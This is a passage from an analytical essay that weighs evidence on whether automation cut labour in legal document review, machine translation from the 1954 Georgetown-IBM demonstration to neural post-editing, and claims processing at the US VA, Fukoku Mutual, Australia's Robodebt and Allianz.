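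Another customer story, Relativity's *eLaw Saves $258,000 in High-Stakes Document Review*, uses more than one baseline. A legal team spent 181 hours reviewing 7,108 documents, and the company estimates that reading everything would have taken 1,203 hours. That would be a saving of 1,022 hours, but the team reported 861. At the team's pace, the smaller saving fits a baseline of about 41,000 documents, roughly the number that were eventually labelled, while 1,203 hours would cover about 47,000. The story's heading starts from 80,000 documents.

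Replays have a firmer baseline when people have read the whole collection. For *The Tested Effectiveness of Equivio>Relevance in Technology Assisted Review* (2014), the law firm Winston & Strawn ran Equivio's software on about 300,000 documents that contract lawyers had already coded. The firm correctly predicted that its part of the software process would take 14 days, but this was a projection of how long the process would take, not of how much labour it would save.

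Some replays still estimate the cost of the human review. Consilio's *Proof of Capabilities* reports a saving of about 63%, or $960,000, compared with the vendor's estimate of what its client had spent. Even a replay with exact records is weak evidence of the savings in cases where nobody would have read the whole collection.

### Review by language models

Generative AI replaces the first step of TAR, in which software learns from documents that lawyers have coded. A language model instead receives written instructions about what is relevant and labels each document, often with a reason. Lawyers still need to try out the instructions on sample documents, test recall and check for privilege. The studies and court records described above predate these tools, so they do not measure the tools' accuracy or the hours saved. A randomised trial that counted all the hours and included a blind check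 of the labels would measure both.

Readers can easily mistake savings from older software for savings from newer AI tools. Relativity has renamed its platform Relativity aiR to reflect its use of AI, and its earlier customer stories now appear under that name. One of them, *Legility Uses Analytics to Decrease Data Volume by 99% on ERISA Matter*, reports nearly 8,000 review hours saved, but with the older Assisted Review and analytics tools.

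The Lawson bill gives a rough idea of what a language model could save in a similar case. The first reading took about two-thirds of the 4,400 hours but made up only 23% of the $754,000 review bill, because contract lawyers did it at low rates. If a model had done this reading perfectly and at no cost, hours would have fallen by about two-thirds and spending by less than a quarter. A model that labelled the whole collection would have saved money on the first reading only if it cost less than 53 cents a document, including testing.

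A model could save more if it also took over some of the second reading or drafted the log of privileged documents, since this work costs several times as much per hour. Mistakes in this work are also more serious. Even with two levels of human review, Spirit ended up in a dispute over documents it had handed to Lawson and then reclaimed.

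## Did machine translation cut translators' hours?

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM said the company would design a machine specifically for translation, which should be ready in three to five years. Leon Dostert, who led the project for Georgetown, forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" electronic translation might be an accomplished fact in important areas of several languages. Hutchins's *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* collects these predictions from newspapers of the time.

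Neither man forecast how many hours machine translation would save. But a year later Dostert claimed the experiment had shown that people did not need to edit the text before or after the machine translated it. If that had been true of ordinary text, the machine would have done all of the translator's work.

### Sixty chosen sentences

The system had a vocabulary of 250 words, six rules and a little over 60 sentences. It looked up each Russian word, or each stem and ending, and found one or two English equivalents with numerical codes attached. One stem could mean either "coal" or "angle". Its code made the computer check the next entry, the word's ending, whose code selected "angle". Other rules swapped the order of two words or left one out.

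The translations were good because the linguists had chosen sentences that six rules could handle. According to Hutchins, the sentences contained no negatives, questions, past tenses or subordinate clauses. The chemistry sentences followed a few patterns, so the team could have added more like them. Most of the other sentences relied on dictionary entries that served only one sentence, and this method could not be extended to new text.

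The New York Herald Tribune reported that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, which is 80 times the vocabulary of the 1954 Georgetown system with only 17 times the rules. But common words have many meanings in ordinary text, and the right one can depend on the subject of the whole passage. Georgetown later abandoned the 1954 approach.

### The audit of 1966

In 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the government agencies funding machine translation research. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reported that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human help, and that none was in prospect. When Georgetown tried to produce useful translations in 1962, people had to correct the output (post-editing). The corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary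 human translation.

The forecast had therefore not come true by the date it gave. ALPAC's cost figures for a different system, which the US Air Force used daily, are more mixed. Post-edited machine translation cost the Air Force $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $40 for its staff translators and $33 for contractors. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government agency that employed specialists working part-time at home, charged the equivalent of $21.60. Machine translation was 10% cheaper than the Air Force's own translators but two-thirds more expensive than the cheapest human alternative. ALPAC thought the $36 figure was too low because it left out overheads.

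Translating was also only part of the cost. About $17 of the $40 for a staff translation went on proofreading and on laying out the pages again with their figures and equations. Even a free and perfect machine could not have saved more than 57% of the cost unless it also did some of that work.

ALPAC also ran a small trial in which 23 translators translated one passage from a Russian book and post-edited a machine translation of another. They averaged 8.7 words a minute on both tasks. The four slowest translators sped up from 5.3 words a minute to 8.5 when they post-edited, but the four fastest slowed from 16.3 to 10.4, so an agency would have needed more hours of work if it had given them the machine's output.

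Skipping post-editing shifted work to the readers. ALPAC estimated that raw machine output cost about $14 less per 1,000 words than the cheapest human translation, but that each reader needed nearly five more minutes to read it, which cost 80 cents in salary. With eighteen readers, the extra reading time cost more than the translation saved. One agency routinely made 175 copies of a translation, and if one person read each copy, the net loss would have been about $126 per 1,000 words.

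ALPAC ended most US government funding for machine translation for some twenty years, and its critics raise reasonable objections. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects that the committee printed polished sentences from the 1954 demonstration beside the output of four general systems, two of them still prototypes, which were translating text nobody had prepared for them. The comparison was unfair to the later systems, though it shows how little the 1954 demonstration had proved. Hutchins also thinks the committee overstated spending on the research, and he faults it for considering only the needs of American scientists and officials. But one of the four systems translated "guinea pigs" as "the maritime piglets", and Hutchins accepts that the translations were poor.

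The committee was more hopeful about modest aids for translators. At a German military translation agency, a computer printed a glossary of the technical terms in each text, in the order they appeared. In a test with four translators, those without the glossary needed 66% more time on average, which means the glossary saved 40% of translators' time.

### Ninety million words

More than fifty years later, post-editing had reached the same figure. *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023) analysed the translation company TranslateMedia's records from January 2019 to June 2021, which cover 90 million words, 879 freelance linguists and 11 language pairs. A neural translation system, which learns from examples of translated text, first translated about 24 million of the words, and linguists then post-edited the output. Linguists translated the rest themselves.

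Post-editing was 66% faster on average, which is about 40% less time. Terribile calls the 66% a time saving, but it is an increase in words per hour. Speeds varied widely by language pair. Post-editing from English to French was 130% faster and so took 57% less time. From English to Swedish it was 7% slower, even though linguists had post-edited over a million words in that pair.

The result for English to Polish depends on a few very fast jobs. With every job included, post-editing was 18% faster than human translation. Terribile removed the outliers using a standard formula that drops values far outside the middle half of the data. Average speed then fell to 520 words an hour for post-editing and 544 for human translation, which made post-editing 4% slower.

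The jobs removed made up 11% of Polish post-editing and averaged 2,522 words an hour. One, at 9,721 words an hour, was almost certainly a recording error, since the linguist would barely have had time to read the original and the translation, let alone edit a fifth of the text. Terribile could not tell whether others were genuine. She concludes that post-editing reduced speed in 89% of tasks, but her figures show only that those tasks were slower on average. The middle half of Polish jobs ran at 290 to 860 words an hour with post-editing and 270 to 870 without, so post-editing probably made little difference to a typical job.

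Removing outliers sometimes increases the measured gain from post-editing. Across all 11 pairs, it lowers the average speed of human translation by 13% and of post-editing by 7%, so the overall speed gain rises from 66% to about 77%.

The 40% time saving is approximate because Terribile averaged the speeds of individual jobs instead of dividing total words by total hours. It also excludes revision, which a second linguist did for every text, whether or not a machine had drafted it. The company's software deleted any pause of more than two minutes, so the records omit longer spells of research or reading the client's instructions. Suppose a linguist translates 600 words an hour unaided and a reviser checks 2,500. A 1,000-word text then takes 2.07 hours. Revision of post-edited texts was 38% faster on average, and with the average gains at both stages the text takes 1.29 hours, a saving of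 37%. If research and instructions add half an hour with or without machine translation, the saving is 30%.

It is not clear why revision was faster, since the company set the same standard for both kinds of text. Terribile suggests the post-edited texts may have been better or easier, or revisers may have checked them less carefully. If revision needs as much time as before, the saving in the example falls to 26%.

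The largest doubt about the 66% figure is how the texts were selected. Managers and clients chose post-editing for jobs that seemed to suit it, often repetitive, well-structured marketing copy. Some of these texts would also have been quicker to translate by hand, so part of the 66% is probably a selection effect. The size of that effect cannot be determined from the records.

### Controlled tests

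Experiments avoid this problem by having people translate comparable texts with and without machine output. In 2019 Läubli, Amrhein and colleagues tested a neural system on four staff translators at Migros Bank in Switzerland (*Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation*). Each translated two German texts with machine output and two without, for an hour each. With machine output, the translators into French went from 585 to 934 words an hour. Those into Italian went from 453 to 495, a difference small enough to be chance. One of the Italian translators was 8% slower with the machine and produced some of the best translations.

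The baseline in this test was demanding because translators working without machine translation still had their term database and their translation memory, a store of past translations that offers matches for repeated sentences. Independent experts, who did not know which texts had involved machine translation, rated the texts produced with and without it about equally. But the sample was tiny, and five of the six researchers worked for TextShuttle, a machine-translation company, while the sixth worked for the bank.

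*DivEMT* (2022) covers more languages. Eighteen professionals, three for each of six target languages, translated the same English documents from scratch or by post-editing output from Google Translate or the open-source system mBART-50. Post-editing was faster in every language. The speed gain ranged from 32% for Vietnamese to 119% for Dutch with Google Translate, and from 10% for Arabic to 95% for Italian with mBART-50. Because the gain depended on both the language and the system, a buyer cannot apply a figure from one language pair to another. The documents were only three to five sentences long, and the researchers did not assess the quality of the finished translations.

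*Perception vs Reality* (Gaspari, Toral and colleagues, 2014), an older study, has the weakest results. It timed 20 media professionals at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle and a Dutch media archive as they translated web pages about history, film and television. They used a statistical system, the generation before neural translation, and had no training in post-editing. Post-editing was faster than translating from scratch in two of the four language directions.

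| Test | Direction | Change in speed | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terribile | All 11 pairs | +66% | −40% |
| Terribile | English to French | +130% | −57% |
| Terribile | English to Swedish | −7% | +8% |
| Läubli and colleagues | German to French | +60% | −37% |
| Läubli and colleagues | German to Italian | +9% | −8% |
| *DivEMT*, Google | English to Dutch | +119% | −54% |
| *DivEMT*, Google | English to Vietnamese | +32% | −24% |
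| Gaspari and colleagues | Dutch to English | +14% | −12% |
| Gaspari and colleagues | English to German | +4% | −3% |
| Gaspari and colleagues | English to Dutch | −8% | +9% |
| Gaspari and colleagues | German to English | −19% | +24% |

The age of the system does not explain all the differences. Gaspari and colleagues cite a 2012 test at the software company Autodesk, in which post-editing raised productivity by 37% to 92%, depending on the language. The type of text and the translators' experience probably account for much of the gap between that test and Gaspari and colleagues' own. Literary text gains less than the best of these results. Terribile cites an experiment on a novel in which translators went from 503 words an hour to 685 with a neural system, which cut the time per word by 27%.

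Together, the tests indicate that machine translation reduces the time it takes to produce a first version, often by a quarter to a half with neural systems and sometimes by almost nothing. They are better evidence than the 1954 demonstration because professionals worked on text that nobody had tailored to the machine.

### Translators who underrated the machine

Some translators have underestimated how much time AI saves them, whereas programmers have overestimated it. In *DivEMT*, 4 of the 18 translators felt post-editing was slower, although the researchers measured speed gains for all 18. The researchers think a few bad mistranslations influenced these opinions more than the average sentence did.

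The 2014 study is weaker evidence for this than its abstract implies. The abstract says that users thought post-editing was slower in all the language pairs, but the paper's results show that those who translated from Dutch to English correctly thought it was slightly faster. Staff also judged correctly that it was slower from German to English and from English to Dutch. They were wrong only about English to German, where they thought it was slower when it was faster. Five people gave their opinions on that pair, and the gain was 3.5%, which would be easy for anyone to misjudge.

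The study does show that translators can work faster with a method they don't prefer. Post-editing saved the five Dutch-to-English translators more time than it saved any other group, yet four of them preferred to translate from scratch and the fifth had no preference. A survey of whether translators like the tool could therefore understate the saving, and a survey of enthusiastic volunteers could overstate it.

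### Edit distance and pay

Clients usually buy translation by the word, so a freelance translator who works faster at the same rate earns more per hour, while the client pays the same. The client saves money only by lowering the rate, and that saving doesn't depend on whether the work has become faster.

With an average gain of 66%, a rate of 60% of the normal price would leave hourly earnings almost unchanged. But if a company paid this rate for every language, linguists who post-edit at the average gain for their language pair in Terribile's data would earn 38% more per hour from English to French and 44% less into Swedish. Translators may still accept such terms. In ALPAC's trial, 11 of the 20 who answered the question said they would post-edit regularly for less per word, and ten of those 11 would have earned less per hour as a result.

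Some translation companies try to allow for these differences by basing pay on edit distance. This is the smallest number of character changes that would turn the machine's draft into the final text, as a share of the text's length. It is easy to calculate, and it seems reasonable that a draft with more corrections took longer to correct.

Edit distance measures changes to the text, but translators spend much of their time reading, researching and making decisions. If a translator spends ten minutes checking the dose in a medicine leaflet and finds that the machine had it right, the edit distance is zero. Replacing a product's name in forty places with one command takes seconds but produces a large edit distance. A translator paid by edit distance would therefore earn nothing for the ten-minute check but would be paid for the replacement. Paying this way also gives translators a reason to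 rewrite sentences that were already good enough.

Terribile's data confirm that the link between editing and speed is loose. She measured it with Kendall's tau, which is −1 if more editing always goes with lower speed and 0 if the two are unrelated. For corrections to the machine's output, tau was −0.37. This means that in roughly 68 of every 100 random pairs of jobs, the more heavily edited job was slower, compared with 50 expected by chance. When she included edits to translation memory matches and repeated sentences, tau was −0.19, or about 60 pairs in 100. The weaker link may be partly because the company locked exact matches so that nobody could edit them.

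Edit distance may still be useful for comparing systems or languages over many texts. In *DivEMT*, translators generally edited less in the languages where they gained more speed, but that pattern is too coarse to set the price of one person's job. Paying for measured hours would be more accurate, but companies would have to trust or monitor their freelancers, and translators would have less reason to work quickly.

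### Room for larger savings

All of these measurements predate the general use of large language models for translation, so they cannot show how much time a translator saves with the models of 2026. They may understate the saving, since *DivEMT* found larger gains with the better of its two systems.

Revision speeds give a rough idea of how much more time could be saved. Revisers of post-edited text in Terribile's data typically covered 1,990 to 5,540 words an hour. If a model's draft were good enough to check like a finished translation, at 3,000 words an hour, a linguist who translates 600 words an hour unaided would save 80% of the time on that stage. This is twice the average saving in 2019–21, and a person would still read every sentence. A customer who also dropped the second linguist would save more, but would rely on a single check.

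### Staffing plans

Terribile cites a 2020 study of 20 linguists at the European Commission's translation department, whose individual averages ranged from 450 to 720 words an hour unaided and from 410 to 910 when post-editing machine translation. The fastest gained a good deal, but the slowest may have gained nothing. Gaspari and colleagues cite a 2012 evaluation for the European Parliament that tried to estimate the benefits in advance by grading machine-translated segments. Evaluators judged 21% ready to use and 32% of no use. Neither result is enough to determine how many translators an institution needs, which also depends on how many pages it wants translated and how carefully someone must check them.

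Canada's federal Translation Bureau, which serves government departments and private clients, plans to shed 339 employees over five years through retirements and resignations, according to *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (Morrison, 2026). The government's summary of the bureau's business plan for 2025 to 2030 gives financial viability as the reason, so the 339 posts can't be treated as a forecast of labour that AI will save.

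AI may nevertheless affect the plan. In June 2026 the government announced that it had made its AI translation tool available across the public service (Government of Canada, *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service*, 2026). Departments that use the tool may order less from the bureau, which would then need fewer translators even if none of them worked any faster. Semah (2026), in *Traduction*, lists AI, budget cuts and economic pressure as the forces affecting Canadian translators, and a fall in staff numbers is not enough to determine which of them caused it.

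The early signs on quality are poor. MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reports many translation errors in GCtranslate's first six months. Unions and opposition members of parliament have denounced the cuts, and the title of Rebei (2026), *« Le français en paye le prix »* ("French is paying the price"), quotes one complaint. The unions and the opposition both have an interest in the outcome, and the error count is hard to interpret without the number of words translated and the error rate of the translators whom the tool replaces.

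The plan runs until 2030. Payroll records will show whether the 339 employees have left, but the saving in labour also depends on people outside the bureau. If an official spends an hour correcting a text that a translator would have produced in half an hour, the bureau's costs fall but the government's total labour rises. The Canadian government could repeat ALPAC's calculation about readers by recording how long its staff spend correcting GCtranslate's output.

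## Did automation cut the labour of processing claims?

Insurers and benefits agencies decide whether each claimant is entitled to money and how much to pay. Much of this work is finding facts in documents, so it looks well suited to automation. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has automated parts of it, and auditors have examined the results in detail. VA pays monthly compensation to people whose injuries or illnesses come from military service. In fiscal year 2025 it paid over $195 billion to more than 6.9 million veterans and relatives, according to testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress (Thomas, 2026, *VA Disability Benefits*).

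Between January 2025 and April 2026, VA's average time to process a claim fell from 141 days to 81, which officials partly credited to software. But these figures measure how long veterans waited, which can change a great deal even if staff work the same hours.

### Days elapsed and hours worked

A disability claim starts with intake, when VA receives and records the application. A veterans service representative then gathers the evidence, which includes military and medical records and often a new medical exam. A more specialised employee, the rater, reads the evidence and sets a disability rating between 0 and 100%, which determines the monthly payment. VA then sends a notice explaining the decision. A veteran who disagrees can ask for a higher-level review or take the case to the Board of Veterans' Appeals.

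Deciding is one of the quickest steps. Paul Shute, who used to direct VA's benefits automation, told The War Horse, a news outlet that covers the military, that about 86% of the time a claim was pending was spent gathering evidence, making sense of it and giving the veteran a decision. Some of those days involve no work by VA staff. Contractors carried out 93% of disability exams in fiscal 2024, according to earlier GAO testimony, *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2025). A three-week wait for an exam makes the claim take three weeks longer but adds almost no work for VA staff.

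Waiting times also depend on the length of the queue. Suppose an office receives and processes 10 claims a day and has 1,000 waiting, so a new claim takes 100 days. Staff then work overtime and finish 12 a day for 200 days, which cuts the queue to 600. When they go back to 10 a day, a new claim takes 60 days. The wait has fallen by 40%, although each claim needs as much labour as before. Because the wait stays shorter after the overtime ends, a later observer could easily credit the improvement to software the office had bought in the meantime.

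Automation can also cut labour without shortening the wait, as in Bartolucci and Vivo's model of AI drafts. A file still has to wait for the exam results, however quickly staff handle it.

### The promise of Automated Decision Support

VA opened an Office of Automated Benefits Delivery in October 2021. Its main product, Automated Decision Support, searches a veteran's records and compiles a summary sheet for the rater. VA wanted it to reduce the time staff spend on administrative tasks, such as sifting through records that can run to thousands of pages. A charter signed in February 2022 added the goals of faster decisions, fewer unnecessary exams and fewer manual steps.

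These goals don't include a number of hours, and neither do more recent statements. VA's press secretary says in Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* that extending the tool to more conditions will reduce claims processors' workload. An official quoted in GovCIO Media's *VA Modernization Effort Dramatically Cuts Benefits Claims Backlog* says digitised records save "hours of manual review". The outcome can therefore show whether labour fell, but not whether it fell as far as VA expected.

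The tool combines machine learning with fixed rules. For a high blood pressure claim, text-recognition software converts scanned and handwritten pages into digital text. Language-processing models then pick out details such as blood pressure readings, dates and medicines, and a rule-based search selects what goes on the sheet. VA's contracts require vendors to interpret typed records with 95% accuracy and handwritten ones with 85%. The rater decides the claim and must review all the evidence, including records the software cannot search.

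### Sixty blood pressure claims

VA first tried the tool in Boise, Idaho, in December 2021, on claims from veterans who already received compensation for high blood pressure and wanted a higher rating. It chose this condition because the criteria are numerical. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA’s Claims Automation Project* (2023) examined 60 of the first 183 claims.

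In a sample of 30 claims completed by May 2022, 11 summary sheets (37%) were inaccurate or unreliable. In a second sample of 30, from June to September, 17 (57%) were. The samples are small, so the rise could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the sheets improved. One sheet listed a reading from 1902 for a veteran born in 1959 and presented oxygen levels as blood pressures. Another left out one of three readings taken on the same day. The rater appeared to use only the two on the sheet and granted an increase that the full record did not support.

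VA's own reviewers had reported 100% accuracy for sheets that the inspector general found deficient. VA later explained that it had counted a deficiency as an error only if the software's logic was faulty. A contractor that used a broader test found errors on all 37 sheets it checked.

Raters reached the wrong decision on 16 of the 60 claims (27%). The inspector general attributed these errors mainly to VA's instructions to the raters. VA had told them in an email that a single blood pressure reading could be enough to decide a claim, whereas its manual requires three readings at an exam. VA's lawyers thought the law allowed a decision on one reading, but VA's health service disagreed in a medical opinion. VA's national reviewers checked 35 automated cases decided on one reading and found that 27 needed correction.

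The 27% is therefore a poor measure of how often the software misled people. The inspector general also did not review a matching sample of claims processed without the tool, so the review cannot show whether automation made decisions less accurate. VA reported that its routine checks found 97% accuracy for high blood pressure ratings made with automation, against about 95% for ratings made without it. VA called this an early indication. The inspector general found that those checks had covered only three of the first 183 claims.

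The instruction about single readings matters for labour because it let raters skip an exam. VA paid over $5 billion for just over 3 million contracted exams in fiscal 2024, or roughly $1,700 each. A tool that found enough evidence in existing records to avoid a tenth of them would save about $500 million a year, slightly more than the $485 million IBM contract that includes Automated Decision Support. The saving would be cashable if VA pays for each exam. But raters in the Boise project skipped some necessary exams, and when VA has to reopen a claim, it must pay for the exam and decide the claim a second time.

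The VA Office of Inspector General concluded that the sheets did not reduce the burden of reviewing evidence by hand, and raters said the sheets were less helpful than expected. VA did report 20% fewer manual steps for automated claims. The inspector general accepted that automation would generally reduce the number of steps, because the software took over the first step of the service representative's work. But a count of steps cannot be converted into hours, because some steps take seconds and others take much longer.

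Jason Anderson, a former rater in Boise, had a more favourable experience than the raters in the review. He told The War Horse that the tool definitely increased the number of claims he could process, although he often had to find what it had missed or fix an error. This is one person's self-report, but it describes a net saving after checking.

### Was the system faster at all?

VA told the inspector general in January 2023 that a traditional claim for a higher blood pressure rating took 61.3 days and an automated one took 25.1 days. A few months earlier, a VA technology official had said that staff could not yet determine the effect of automation. The head of quality sampling warned that automated claims might be faster only because staff dealt with them first, an advantage that would disappear once every claim had priority. The inspector general recommended that VA develop measures to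 compare the speed of the two processes.

VA agreed in principle but thought it had already done enough. By June 2023 it had completed 268,242 high blood pressure claims of all kinds, 19,774 of them with the tool. The automated claims took 122.7 days on average, compared with 168.9 for the others. MITRE, a research organisation that VA had hired, estimated a similar saving of 45 days per claim.

| Claims | Before or without the tool | After or with the tool | Fall in days |
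|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rating for high blood pressure, reported January 2023 | 61.3 | 25.1 | 59% |
| All high blood pressure claims, to June 2023 | 168.9 | 122.7 | 27% |
| All disability claims, January 2025 to April 2026 | 141 | 81 | 43% |
| All disability claims, January 2025 to September 2026 | 141.5 | 75.6 | 47% |

The advantage was proportionally much smaller in the wider programme than in the first trial. Priority treatment of the early claims could explain the difference, but the later figures also cover different types of claim. Both comparisons may contain a selection effect, since VA used the tool only in certain offices and on claims that qualified for it. VA could have removed this problem by randomly assigning eligible claims to the tool, but it said it preferred to spend its limited resources on improving the software.

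The last two rows compare all claims at different dates, whether or not staff used the tool, so they are weaker evidence about automation than the first two, though they have received far more publicity.

### Hiring, overtime and the queue

VA added more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024, The War Horse reports. The Boise office had between 40 and 50 employees in 2019 and about 170 by May 2025. New employees need training before they work at full speed, so people hired in 2023 or 2024 could still have been raising output in 2025.

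The new administration then froze hiring and made overtime mandatory. The requirement began in May 2025, stopped during the government shutdown in October and resumed in December. Service representatives and raters had to work 25 extra hours a month, according to a union cited in *VA Processing Claims at a Faster Pace*, an article from Veterans of Foreign Wars. That is about 14% more hours for a full-time employee.

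VA also changed how it distributes work between offices and made its digital records easier to search. GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* reports that VA attributed the faster service to both its use of resources and decision-support tools. VFW's *Faster Decisions, Stronger Outcomes* lists hiring and overtime alongside automation. According to MeriTalk, Representative Mark Takano, the senior Democrat on the House veterans' committee, said the improvement was largely the existing system and its employees "performing as expected".

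The number of claims completed is more informative than the average wait. Higham's *Are Veterans Better or Worse Off After 2 Years of Trump?* reports that VA processed just over 3 million claims in fiscal 2025 and 3.11 million in fiscal 2026. Output rose by less than 4%, while the average wait fell to almost half its January 2025 length, so most of the fall in waiting time must have come from working through the queue.

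If staff had worked the same total hours in both years, labour per claim would have fallen by at most 3.5%. The true change could be larger or smaller, because employees who left during the hiring freeze would have reduced total hours and a longer period of overtime would have increased them. The mix of easy and difficult claims may also have changed. But these figures give no evidence that labour per claim fell by close to 47%.

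Automation may still have saved more labour than this comparison shows. VA had extended the tool to many conditions before fiscal 2025, so both years' figures would reflect any labour it was saving by then. VA completed record numbers of claims in this period and might have needed even more overtime without the tool. The available figures do not separate the tool's contribution from the work of the new employees.

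### Accuracy and returned claims

Faster decisions save less labour if more of them have to be redone. In spring 2026 VA raters decided about 94% of individual medical issues correctly, against a target of 98%. VA officials called this the highest rate in two years. But many claims contain several issues, and VA processed only about 83% or 84% of whole claims without an error. The two figures are consistent, since a claim with three issues, each with a 94% chance of being decided correctly, would have an 83% chance of being free of errors.

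VA prefers the higher figure because it shows staff which issues cause trouble, whereas the lower figure counts a whole claim as wrong if it contains one mistake. The higher figure is a reasonable basis for deciding what to train people in, but the lower one is more useful for estimating labour, since a single wrong issue can be enough to bring a claim back.

The tool probably isn't the main reason VA misses its 98% accuracy target. Accuracy has been below that level for more than a decade. It was close to 97% in spring 2022, fell to 90% by the end of the Biden administration and then recovered to 94%. VA extended the tool to more conditions over these years, so accuracy did not simply fall as automation spread. The arrival and training of new employees fits the pattern better. However, Hogan (2026) reports in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* that employees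 complain of an automated tool making mistakes that can delay or deny benefits.

Some of the labour saved on first decisions may only have been postponed. *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) reports that the number of pending higher-level reviews had doubled since January 2025. VA replies that the share of decisions that veterans appeal has stayed at about 11%. Even at a constant appeal rate, pending reviews accumulate whenever they arrive faster than staff complete them. Elizabeth Curda of the GAO told The War Horse that appeals have historically risen as the backlog of first claims fell.

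A full count of labour would therefore cover each claim through its last appeal and include work done outside VA. A lawyer for veterans told The War Horse that his staff now check by hand whether the software has overlooked evidence.

### Survivors' claims with no human decision

VA has gone further with some claims from the families of veterans who died of a service-related condition. Software reads the application and the death certificate, applies fixed rules, approves the claim, authorises payment and writes the letter. If the rules don't support approval, the claim goes to a person, so the software never refuses a claim. Processing a survivor's claim by hand involves several employees, and different people may enter and authorise the decision.

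The clearest saving in VA's record comes from claims that software grants, because these may need no staff time at all. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) estimated about 8,100 such grants in the year to August 2024. It did not measure how long staff would have taken to process the same claims by hand. If each had needed three hours, the software would have saved about 24,000 hours, or the work of roughly 14 full-time employees.

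The review nevertheless found a legal or procedural deficiency in at least 8,000 of the decisions or their letters. Most decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. At least 7,000 notices left out findings in the survivor's favour, which the law requires VA to report because they bind later decision-makers. Many of the other faults were minor, such as listing disabilities in the wrong order on an internal form.

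Few of these faults led to incorrect payments. The evidence supported most of the grants, and the inspector general found payment errors in only 9 of the 160 decisions it sampled. From this sample it estimated that at least 2% of all the grants led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million. It took that figure from the bottom of the statistical range to be cautious, and the central estimate was $6.7 million. Both sums include underpayments as well as overpayments, so neither is the amount VA could recover.

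VA replied that its automated decisions "comply with all legal requirements", but it promised to improve the letters and move to a new system. It also agreed to revise its quality checklist, though it objected to any suggestion that software and people should be checked in the same way. It argued that checklists for manual work are used to find inconsistency between employees, a problem that software following fixed rules doesn't have.

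VA has a point, because one correction to a rule can fix every later decision without anyone inspecting each one. But a wrong rule repeats its error until somebody corrects it. A VA analyst reported the missing evidence lists in April 2020, and VA closed the report that month without changing anything. The inspector general found similar errors in decisions from autumn 2025.

The two sides also disagreed about whether VA had told Congress enough. Under a 2022 law, VA was to explain how it would follow certain principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end". VA's lawyers read these principles as aspirations. By July 2026 the VA Office of Inspector General had closed its recommendations on the checklist and the legal question, but its recommendation to bring decisions and letters into line with the rules remained open.

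Some of the apparent saving came from the software skipping work that the manual required of people. Until March 2025, for example, staff were supposed to write a long explanation of each survivor decision, while the software wrote a short one. VA then dropped the requirement for everyone. Employees had often ignored it, but when they did follow it, VA could have saved their time without any software by dropping the requirement.

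### Has anyone counted the hours?

None of these audits or VA's published replies to them gives the staff hours needed to complete a claim with and without automation. VA told the inspector general in 2023 that it occasionally analysed time and cost savings, but its published reply contains no results. Similarly, Thomas notes that when VA began building its paperless claims system in 2009, it set no goals for response times or user satisfaction, which made progress difficult to measure.

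A randomised trial could provide the missing data on labour hours if VA recorded how long each employee had a file open and included time spent on exams and appeals. The trial would be most useful before VA introduces its next generation of tools. VA expects to use generative AI for document intake, classification and "preliminary adjudication", although it has indefinitely paused a program that would have proposed a rating for the rater to approve.

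### Fukoku Mutual's 34 posts

Unlike VA, the Japanese life insurer Fukoku Mutual Life made a precise forecast. Around the start of 2017, it announced that it would use a system based on IBM's Watson, a machine-learning product, to help calculate payouts. The system would extract details such as the length of a hospital stay and the type of operation from medical certificates. Staff would still approve each payment.

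Press reports at the time said the company expected to replace 34 employees by the end of March 2017 and save about 140 million yen a year. The system would cost 200 million yen to install and 15 million yen a year to run. If the annual saving is stated before running costs, the system would pay for itself in 1.6 years, consistent with the company's forecast of less than two years.

Fukoku Mutual's forecast included a date and a number of posts, so the company could have confirmed it within months. There seems to be no published follow-up on the number of posts removed, the hours spent checking Watson's output or the actual saving. Articles about jobs lost to AI often cite the case, although it is evidence only of a plan to cut them.

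### Robodebt

The outcome of Robodebt, the Australian government's scheme to recover welfare overpayments, is much better documented. The scheme began in 2015 and used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning. Its software divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported while claiming benefits.

Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging spreads that income across the year at A$500 a fortnight, including the fortnights when the student had no work, and so creates a false debt. Previously, government staff investigated such discrepancies and could ask employers for pay records. Robodebt removed most of that work, and the people accused of owing money had to find old payslips themselves.

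Successive budgets included projected savings of about A$4.8 billion, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023. The commission put the actual savings at about A$406 million and the cost at about A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. The government had conceded in court in 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and it later repaid hundreds of millions of dollars.

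Most of the forecast savings were money recovered from claimants or not paid to them, so the shortfall does not measure labour, but it does show what can happen when a forecast treats human checks purely as a cost. The government had also used the checks to find out whether a debt was real. Without them, it could produce far more debt notices with the same staff, but it then had to pay for refunds, legal action and an inquiry.

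### Insurers' claims-handling costs

Private insurers have also begun to automate small claims. In 2025 Allianz introduced a group of AI agents in Australia to process claims of up to A$500 for food spoiled during power cuts, with a person making the final decision. It reported an 80% reduction in the time to process and settle a claim. Like VA's 81 days, this figure measures elapsed time, which can fall even if employees spend just as long on each claim.

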